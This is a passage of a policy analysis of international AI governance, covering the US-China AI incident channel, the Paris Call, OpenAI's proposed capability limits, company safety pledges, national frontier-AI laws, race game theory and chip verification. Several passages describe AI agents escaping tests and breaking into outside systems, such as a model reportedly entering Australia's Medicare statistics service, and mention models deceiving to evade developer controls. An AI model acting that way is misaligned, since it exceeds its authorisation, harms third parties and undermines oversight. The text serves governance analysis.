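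An AI agent could escape from a test in California and break into a Chinese power company. Chinese investigators might trace the attack to American computers and suspect the US military. A quick warning from Washington could explain what had happened and help the company shut the agent out. For this to work, the lab running the test would have to notice the escape and tell the US government, which would have to warn Beijing before anyone retaliated. Beijing would also have to believe the warning, even though a government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident.

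Trump and Xi approved the idea during Xi's visit to Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government published its own summary. China's, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), lists AI seventh. The governments would set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. They also "agree to establish" a channel for incidents.

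The White House used almost the same words, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term. The difference could matter if negotiators ever have to define which systems the channel covers.

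China's commerce ministry said China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue within the September round of economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This puts AI on the agenda of meetings that both governments want to continue. It also puts economic officials in charge of the subject, which Amodei had warned against in the Security Council that week, and exposes it to tariff disputes.

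Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways of keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods would provide some of the cooperation Guterres requested in September. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not mention these subjects.

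Bessent's proposal became an agreement between two presidents in five days, but the same article found that by 17 November, more than seven weeks later, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should follow an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side might still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

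A hotline is also of little use if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly and colleagues sensibly argue for talking regularly before the first AI crisis, because officials who already know each other are more likely to answer.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

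The next day Bessent announced a further agreement on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says the leaders agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is much narrower, because an army could follow it and still let a drone choose its own targets once a battle had started. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so either version would extend that understanding. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the new agreement would work.

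The two countries kept competing throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent argued that American labs had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Tariffs are still unresolved, and the presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

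### China's support for the UN

China has backed a larger UN role while talking to Washington directly. In October 2023 it proposed discussing an international AI institution within the UN, and in 2025 it published an action plan with the UN as the main channel for governing AI. China also voted to appoint the Scientific Panel, which the United States opposed. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

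China also proposed its own organisation in July 2025, when its premier, Li Qiang, suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it as a way to coordinate rules and standards and to help developing countries benefit from AI. This would appeal to many governments that want computing power and skills as well as safety. American officials would probably see a body based in Shanghai as a way to spread Chinese standards, since they made a similar complaint in their AI Action Plan.

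China gains from supporting the UN, where developing countries form a majority and many of them resent American control over chips. This support has required little of China so far, because no UN body can inspect a Chinese lab. China did not join the European-led call for binding safety measures in September. Its position is friendlier to Guterres than Trump's, but it is hard to tell whether China would accept the independent oversight Guterres wants until somebody proposes inspections.

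After Xi and Trump launched their dialogue, China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing evidently does not think it must choose between bilateral and multilateral arrangements.

### The Paris Call and Macron's case for independent audits

France instead worked with a mixed group of governments and companies. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

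The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. Even so, the call covers the two companies whose models escaped from testing that summer. It also shows that an American lab can make promises to foreign governments when its own government prefers not to. But the promises are voluntary, and the words "where appropriate" let a company argue that a particular model needs no outside test.

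The earlier Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace gives some idea of what might follow. Macron launched it in 2018 with about 50 governments and hundreds of companies. The United States stayed out under Trump and joined under Biden in 2021, while China and Russia never joined. The call gained members and helped diplomats discuss acceptable conduct online, but it created no way to punish a government that attacked hospitals or power grids.

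Macron argued in the General Assembly that countries should be able to audit models for themselves, which would address a weakness in all these arrangements. If the US government or OpenAI told France that a model was safe, French officials would need their own experts and access to the model to judge the claim.

Some governments have part of this already. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models before release since 2024, with the developers' consent, and France set up an evaluation institute in 2025. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. This power is stronger than anything in the Paris Call, although it helps less with a model that a lab keeps for internal use and never offers in Europe.

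Independent auditors would make an international agreement easier to trust because several governments could compare results, but the auditors could not stop a dangerous model by themselves. If every country built its own team, most teams would lack either the staff or the bargaining power to test a frontier model properly. Smaller countries would do better to share a team, which brings Macron's idea of national independence closer to the joint testing Guterres proposed.

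### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

Companies could also agree on limits without waiting for governments. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs set evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

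This is more specific than Altman's appeal to the Security Council two months earlier, and it resembles Guterres's "responsible pacing" because development could continue as the safeguards improved. But a limit needs a measurement, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. If it gave the correct one a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity would be 4. At one half it would be 2, and a model that predicted perfectly would score 1. In general, for a text of N words or word-parts to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N,

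perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Lower scores mean better prediction, and models that predict text better have usually been more capable. The measure takes little compute, and a lab can calculate it before turning a model into an agent. To compare labs fairly, testers would have to use the same secret text and adjust for differences in how models divide words.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. Such training can make a model a much better programmer or hacker without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A lab could therefore stay within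 a perplexity limit and keep making its agents more powerful.

Kaplan's objection is serious because the dangers that worry governments come from what models can do. Perplexity is also a poor guide to how models' abilities compare with people's. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger, Chan and colleagues, 2022) found that fairly small models already outdid people at predicting the next token when those models could barely write a working program. Negotiators could keep perplexity as an early warning and add tests of hacking, biology and the ability to evade monitoring, though each extra test would give the labs something else to dispute.

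Anthropic's response suggests that rival labs can discuss a limit in public and exchange some of the figures it would require, but this is not yet an agreement. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs would have to decide whether to take part, and a company that is behind has little reason to accept a limit that its competitors have almost reached. Chinese participation is possible, since Zhipu AI, a Beijing company, joined Western labs in signing safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. American labs would probably need their government's permission to coordinate a slowdown, given the antitrust claims they already face.

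### Countries left outside the room

Critics object that small agreements exclude most of the people at risk. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Under a two-country channel, Washington would have no duty to tell Australia about such an incident. Australia would probably hear about it anyway because it is a close ally, but Barbados might not.

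The founders of a small group can also write rules for everyone else. In 1989 the G7, a group of rich democracies, created the 16-member Financial Action Task Force to combat money laundering. More than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards. The task force cannot make law, but banks are wary of countries it lists as having weak controls. Barbados, which is not a full member, was on that list from 2020 to 2024.

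Both sides can use this example. A small club spread its standards across the world much faster than a treaty probably would have, by pressuring countries that had little say over them. An AI club could apply similar pressure by denying chips or advanced models to countries that failed its tests. Its members might also neglect what poorer countries want, such as the investment sought in the Bridgetown Call.

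The objection is weaker when a group restricts only itself. If the United States and China agreed to contain their own labs' agents, Australians would be safer without having given up anything. Even if they thought the deal was too lax, they would be no worse off than without it. Excluded countries have a stronger claim to a vote when the members tell them which chips they may buy, or decide for them how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's proposal raises the second problem, since a few companies would choose limits for a technology that affects everyone.

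| Route | Participants | Obligations | Checking | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Exchange views; set up a channel for AI incidents | None announced | Dialogue due in November 2026; none announced for the channel |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts about serious incidents | Outside tests of some models | None |
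| OpenAI's proposed limits | Labs that choose to join | Show adequate safeguards before passing each limit | Perplexity suggested, but Anthropic disputes it | None agreed |
| Guterres's framework | Potentially all 193 UN members | Not settled | Independent oversight, in a form not yet settled | Late November 2027 |

The smaller arrangements have more specific tasks than Guterres's framework, and all but the Paris Call could include the most important actors. None yet has the demanding inspections that make the 1987 missile treaty an attractive precedent.

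Governments can pursue several of these at once. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that the US-China mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". Washington and Beijing could make it easier to follow by publishing their definition of a serious incident and letting other governments adopt it. They could also promise to alert any country whose systems an escaped agent has entered. That promise would have covered Australia in June, and it would not require either government to reveal how its models work.

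## Whether voluntary and uneven safeguards work

The Paris Call and the White House accord both depend on companies keeping their promises. Guterres's September criticism of voluntary pauses, reported by Xinhua, suggests that companies do not keep their safety pledges and that differences between national laws leave gaps. Both claims can be tested. The leading labs have never tried a joint pause, so the evidence has to come from other promises they have made since 2023.

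### Whether companies keep their pledges

Fifteen AI companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included letting testers attack their models in search of flaws, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 percent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

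On average, the 16 companies met 53 percent of the indicators, with scores ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. Eleven scored zero on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 percent. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it describes cannot produce that average. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the American government.

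A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. A company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some of the other scores are generous. Every company got a point for reporting what its models can do, which it would probably have done anyway to sell them. The 53 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often companies kept their word. The study is better evidence for Guterres's complaint about verification, because the White House set up no way to monitor the promises and most companies did not show how they had kept them.

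The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, or soon afterwards, made a promise that is easier to check when they agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025 (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). A safety framework explains which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

Twelve of the 20 signatories published a frontier AI safety policy. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, includes six that had not, among them Mistral of France and Zhipu AI of China. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published other documents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts those two as failures as well, for a total of eight.

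The companies promise rather little in the frameworks themselves. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the industry's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores. The researchers judged only the documents, so a careful company with a vague framework would have scored badly. They also disclosed that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

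In Seoul the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. But each company chooses its own threshold, and all scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" when describing serious steps like a pause, so outsiders would struggle to prove that a company had broken its promise.

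Elon Musk's xAI proposed specific thresholds for dangerous abilities in its draft framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, a model that exceeded the thresholds for hacking. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out.

The newest independent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a company survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to the institute, no company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of much more capable AI.

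The three assessments measure different things, but the same few companies come out near the top.

| Company | White House indicators met by end of 2024 | Score for safety framework, 2025 | Place among nine companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 1st |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2nd |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 3rd |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 4th |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 7th |
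| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | 9th |

The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, and its grades are averages of expert opinion, so a less strict panel might have given higher grades. But anyone can check its finding about pauses against the companies' own documents. The four companies with the best grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

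### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy made conditional promises. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to filter the model's answers more strictly and protect its weights better. If the company could not do this, it would stop training and releasing such models.

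On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to stop. It kept the safeguards it already had, but turned some stronger ones, such as protecting model weights against theft by foreign governments, into recommendations for the whole industry that it said it could not promise to follow on its own.

Its main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post announcing the change:

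- Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation.
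- A single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. RAND, an American research organisation, had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded safety commitments from any lab were worthless. Williams and Freund made more specific criticisms in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. They argued that a real pause would have been a costly and therefore believable signal that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and that it might have pushed governments to act. A report admitting that risks are too high would not have the same effect if the company carried on regardless. They also feared that companies that had modelled their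 frameworks on Anthropic's would now weaken them.

Even so, they came to see the new policy more favourably. The old one gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A footnote also let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. The new policy requires a public report every three to six months on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally. But outside experts have to review these reports only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic will mostly be assessing itself.

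No one has shown that Anthropic released a model its policy obliged it to hold back. It withdrew its promise to hold back such models after 29 months, before keeping it would have required a major sacrifice. A government that had relied on the promise would be in much the same position as if Anthropic had broken it. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Amodei's September promise to slow down as much as necessary is similar but has no thresholds.

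Anthropic's explanation supports Guterres's view of isolated pauses, though a company that would lose money by pausing has an interest in believing it would do no good. The policy also recommends that outside bodies decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

### What companies did without a legal duty

Anthropic published its first safety framework when no law required one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to a report by an international group of scientists, counted at least twelve companies with published or announced frameworks. Companies also published system cards, which describe a model's tests and known problems, for years before California required such disclosures. The public knows about some of the worst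 failures only because companies reported them.

Some pledges changed what the companies did. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the filters in May 2025, and some other companies have introduced similar ones.

Outside testing has also grown without a law requiring it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The tests can alert the government to a dangerous ability while there is still time to act, but the companies can end the agreements.

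Legislators then modelled laws on the companies' frameworks, and California, New York and the EU now require large developers to have one. This is an achievement for voluntary safeguards, since a law written in 2023 might have required the wrong tests. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

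The law may also deserve some of the credit. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Alibaba and two other Chinese developers had not published frameworks, so the institute's reviewers thought their scores mostly reflected Chinese regulation.

### How national laws differ

CSIS compared nine American bills, European rules and voluntary schemes for frontier models as they stood in June 2026. All of them asked developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. They differed mainly in which models they covered and what happens when something goes wrong.

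The United States has no federal law of this kind. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Illinois's governor signed a similar law on 6 July 2026 that also requires yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The table uses California as the American example.

| | Models covered | Before release | Incidents | Maximum fine |
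|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the European Commission | Test the model, reduce serious risks and document both for regulators | Report serious incidents; a code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **California** | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and a report on the model | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
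| **China** | Generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China | Pass a security assessment and register | Report major cybersecurity incidents, usually within hours | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the gravest cybersecurity cases |
| **South Korea** | Trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meeting further criteria | Assess and reduce risks, and send the results to the science ministry | Have a system for handling incidents; no fixed deadline for reporting one | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |

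Of the four, only China requires developers to get clearance from officials before launching a chatbot. Its assessment focuses on what the chatbot says, including politically forbidden, discriminatory and otherwise illegal answers. A model could therefore pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

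California's SB 53 makes companies' own promises partly enforceable, because the state's attorney general can seek a fine if a company breaks its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its framework required, Fortune (2026) reported. But Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, pointed out that the law sets a low bar, since a company picks its own plan and may change it as needed, as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it.

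SB 53 requires large developers in California to publish a material change to their framework within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, and comply with the law by publishing the change. The law does much less about companies that weaken their promises than about those that break them.

### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a San Francisco company with yearly revenue of $2 billion trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. During an internal hacking test, an agent based on the model escapes and breaks into the computers of a payroll firm in Kenya. It causes $20 million of damage but hurts nobody. The company fixes the fault and plans to release the model six weeks later.

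The company does not need anyone's permission to train the model. If it intends to sell the model in Europe, it has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the EU's threshold. In California, its published framework must already cover the risks of using the model internally.

After the escape, the company would first have to decide whether it counts as a critical incident in California. Regulatory Oversight (2025) lists four kinds. Two involve death or injury, and nobody was hurt in Kenya. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls outside testing, in a way that significantly increases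 catastrophic risk. The company's lawyers could argue that the break-in began during a test, or that the agent entered an unsecured system without deceiving anyone.

If they were right, the company would not have to report the break-in within 15 days. Every three months, it would still have to send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to National Law Review. The company might mention the escape in that summary, but Kenya would not receive it.

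The other three sets of rules would probably help even less at this stage. European duties apply mainly to models placed on the EU market, and this one is not yet for sale there. South Korea and China also have little power over a model that nobody has offered in either country. Kenya could ask the payroll firm what happened, but it could hardly make a laboratory in San Francisco answer. The case resembles the real attack on Hugging Face, except that Hugging Face had the skill and publicity to make itself heard.

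At release, the rules have more effect. To enter the European market, the company would have to document its tests and safeguards, including those against loss of control, for the EU's AI Office. It would not need approval, though the Commission could later demand changes or order the model off the market. In California it would publish its report and start selling, and in South Korea it would send the results of its risk assessment to the science ministry. Under the Illinois law, an auditor would check the company's practices once a year, possibly months after the release.

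China would require the company to pass the security assessment before offering the model to the public. That would make little practical difference, because the leading American labs do not offer their models in China. A Chinese developer would have to pass the assessment to launch a chatbot, but it could run the same hacking test beforehand without registering anything.

If the company lied about its tests in documents it gave regulators, and its annual revenue was $2 billion, it could be fined up to $60 million in the EU, $1 million per violation in California and about $20,000 in South Korea. The company earns roughly $38 million a week, so California's fine for one violation would equal less than five hours of revenue. If lying brought the release forward by even a day, the company could easily gain more than that fine. Only the EU fine exceeds a week's revenue. An order to withdraw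 the model could cost far more than any of these fines.

### Stronger national laws or international rules

The evidence supports Guterres well on verification and the unevenness of safeguards, but less well on the blunter claim that companies ignore their pledges. Most of the leading developers published frameworks and ran tests, which is fairly easy. They were much less reliable about promises that could stop them from releasing a model, which they worded vaguely or withdrew.

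National laws could correct much of this. Congress could make American labs report any break-in by an escaped agent, wherever the victim was, and require audits like those in Illinois nationwide. A Senate draft from September would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state laws, so if Congress weakened it before passing it, Americans could have less protection than California and Illinois give them now.

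Washington can already act quickly. CSIS noted that in June 2026 it used export controls to stop people who were not American citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The order shows how much power one government has over a frontier lab. It also gives other countries a reason to want a say in such decisions, because it blocked their citizens from using the models.

A federal law would solve much of the problem that Anthropic described. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would all face the same rules, so none could gain by being the least careful American lab. But Anthropic could still fear Chinese developers, and foreign victims would depend on Congress choosing to protect people who cannot vote for it. The evidence favours international rules over better national ones on these two points.

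The American states have not clearly raced to the bottom. Legislators in California and New York removed compulsory outside evaluation from their bills, in New York after fierce opposition, but Illinois then adopted compulsory audits. States with different laws can learn from each other, and a single international standard agreed in 2024 might have left audits out.

Stricter law also does not guarantee safer companies. Mistral ranked last in the 2026 index even though it is based in the EU, which has the broadest rules. But the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, two months after the index stopped collecting evidence, so it is too early to call the European law a failure. A treaty with strict duties could also fail to make companies safer if governments took years to start enforcing it.

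Wang and colleagues, like the Scientific Panel, found little evidence on how well binding or voluntary rules work, largely because both are so new. The case for binding rules rests instead on how companies have treated the promises that were most expensive to keep, and on how little outsiders can check.

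## Whether rival states could agree on rules and check compliance

An agreement between governments could protect foreign victims and reassure American labs about their Chinese rivals, but only if each side expected the other to keep it.

### Two versions of the race

In a hypothetical example, countries A and B can each keep safeguards on their frontier labs or drop them and race. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

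| | B keeps safeguards | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Like the two labs in the earlier example, each country gains 1 by racing, whether the other races or holds back. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back doesn't solve it, because each country gains by breaking its promise if the other keeps to it.

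Inspections and penalties could make restraint the better choice for each country. Suppose that without them, racing is worth 4 against a careful rival and 2 against a racing one, while holding back is worth 3 and 1. If inspectors catch a racing country with probability p and the penalty is L, the average value of racing falls to 4 − pL and 2 − pL. Restraint is then better in both cases when pL exceeds 1. The penalty therefore has to exceed 2 if inspectors catch half of all cheats and 10 if they catch one in ten, which is far more than the 1 a country gains by racing.

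Nobody can easily impose such a penalty on a superpower. The most likely punishment is that the other country starts racing too, which cuts the cheating country's payoff from 4 to 2. L is therefore at most 2, so inspectors would have to detect cheating more than half the time. They would also have to detect it early, because a country that had already finished its secret model would keep much of the advantage.

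A hurried lab might have an accident that hurts its own country as well, which could lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5. If B keeps its safeguards, A then gets 3 by doing the same and only 2.5 by racing, so neither country gains by cheating. But if A expects B to race, A should still race, since 2 is better than 1. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

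With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Guterres's dialogue could be enough without any penalties, because meetings and shared incident reports might raise each side's confidence above that level. Weak inspections would also help, since even an average penalty of 0.4 for racing would lower the required confidence from 67 to 40 percent.

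Even in a trust dilemma, a country that secretly plans to race has a reason to promise restraint, because its payoff is 2.5 if its rival holds back and 2 if the rival races too. Letting foreign experts into a laboratory would therefore be more convincing than another declaration.

### Which version fits the United States and China

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because it is so dangerous for the winner. In its example, the United States believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and regards losing control of the technology as no worse than Chinese military dominance. A government that feared Chinese dominance much more than losing control might still prefer to race, whatever China did.

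*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how two governments choose between racing to build superintelligence and pausing, depending on how they weigh the harm of a catastrophe against the benefits of winning. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and that pausing carries none. If governments think the harm would be small compared with the benefits, both race. If they think it would be enormously greater, both pause without needing an agreement. In between, they may face a trust dilemma, in which each would pause only if it trusted the other to do so, or the leader may pause while the country behind races to overtake it. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because neither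 side can be sure that racing would succeed.

The researchers think the room for a moratorium is limited today but growing as people become more worried. They cite a 2023 poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. The poll is weak evidence of how Trump and Xi, who would make the decision, see the payoffs. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

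Much of what governments have said and done looks like a prisoner's dilemma. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found that American and Chinese lawmakers both appeared to be retreating from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. Trump and Xi agreed to a channel for AI incidents, but sending alerts demands little of either country, so the agreement doesn't show that either would hold back a powerful model.

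Whether rival states could agree on AI rules and check compliance probably depends on the rule. A country gains almost nothing when its labs let AI agents escape, so a rule on containing them should need little enforcement. A limit on training would need more, because a country that broke it alone might gain a military lead.

The two governments may also have different incentives. If China would hold back as long as America did, but America preferred to race regardless, China would have to race as well. Checks on a training limit therefore have to be strong enough to deter the less cautious government from breaking it.

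### How inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country has described its declared AI work accurately, and look for AI work it has not declared. The second task is harder because a country can show inspectors a data centre that follows the rules and train a forbidden model somewhere else.

Chip records could help with both because few companies can make advanced chips. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). (The board is separate from the Scientific Panel and advises the Secretary-General on science in general.) An international registry could record each new chip at the factory and track it to a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and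 Thiergart, 2025) considers this more effective than searching for secret data centres.

A registry would miss many chips that companies have already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but the paper estimates that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

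Smugglers can also forge documents or sell chips through a string of small resellers. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest checking a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. If a chip replies within a thousandth of a second, it cannot be more than 150 kilometres away, because light travels only 300 kilometres in that time and the signal must go there and back. The method does not work on chips that are still in a warehouse, and it does not show what a chip is computing.

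Governments could already send inspectors to declared data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and classes physical inspection as ready to use. Inspectors would compare the serial numbers on the machines with those in the registry, but a cheat might fool them. In a 2026 American indictment, prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and put dummy servers with copied labels in their place. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check company representatives' credentials against those the company submitted in advance, and make sure the machines work.

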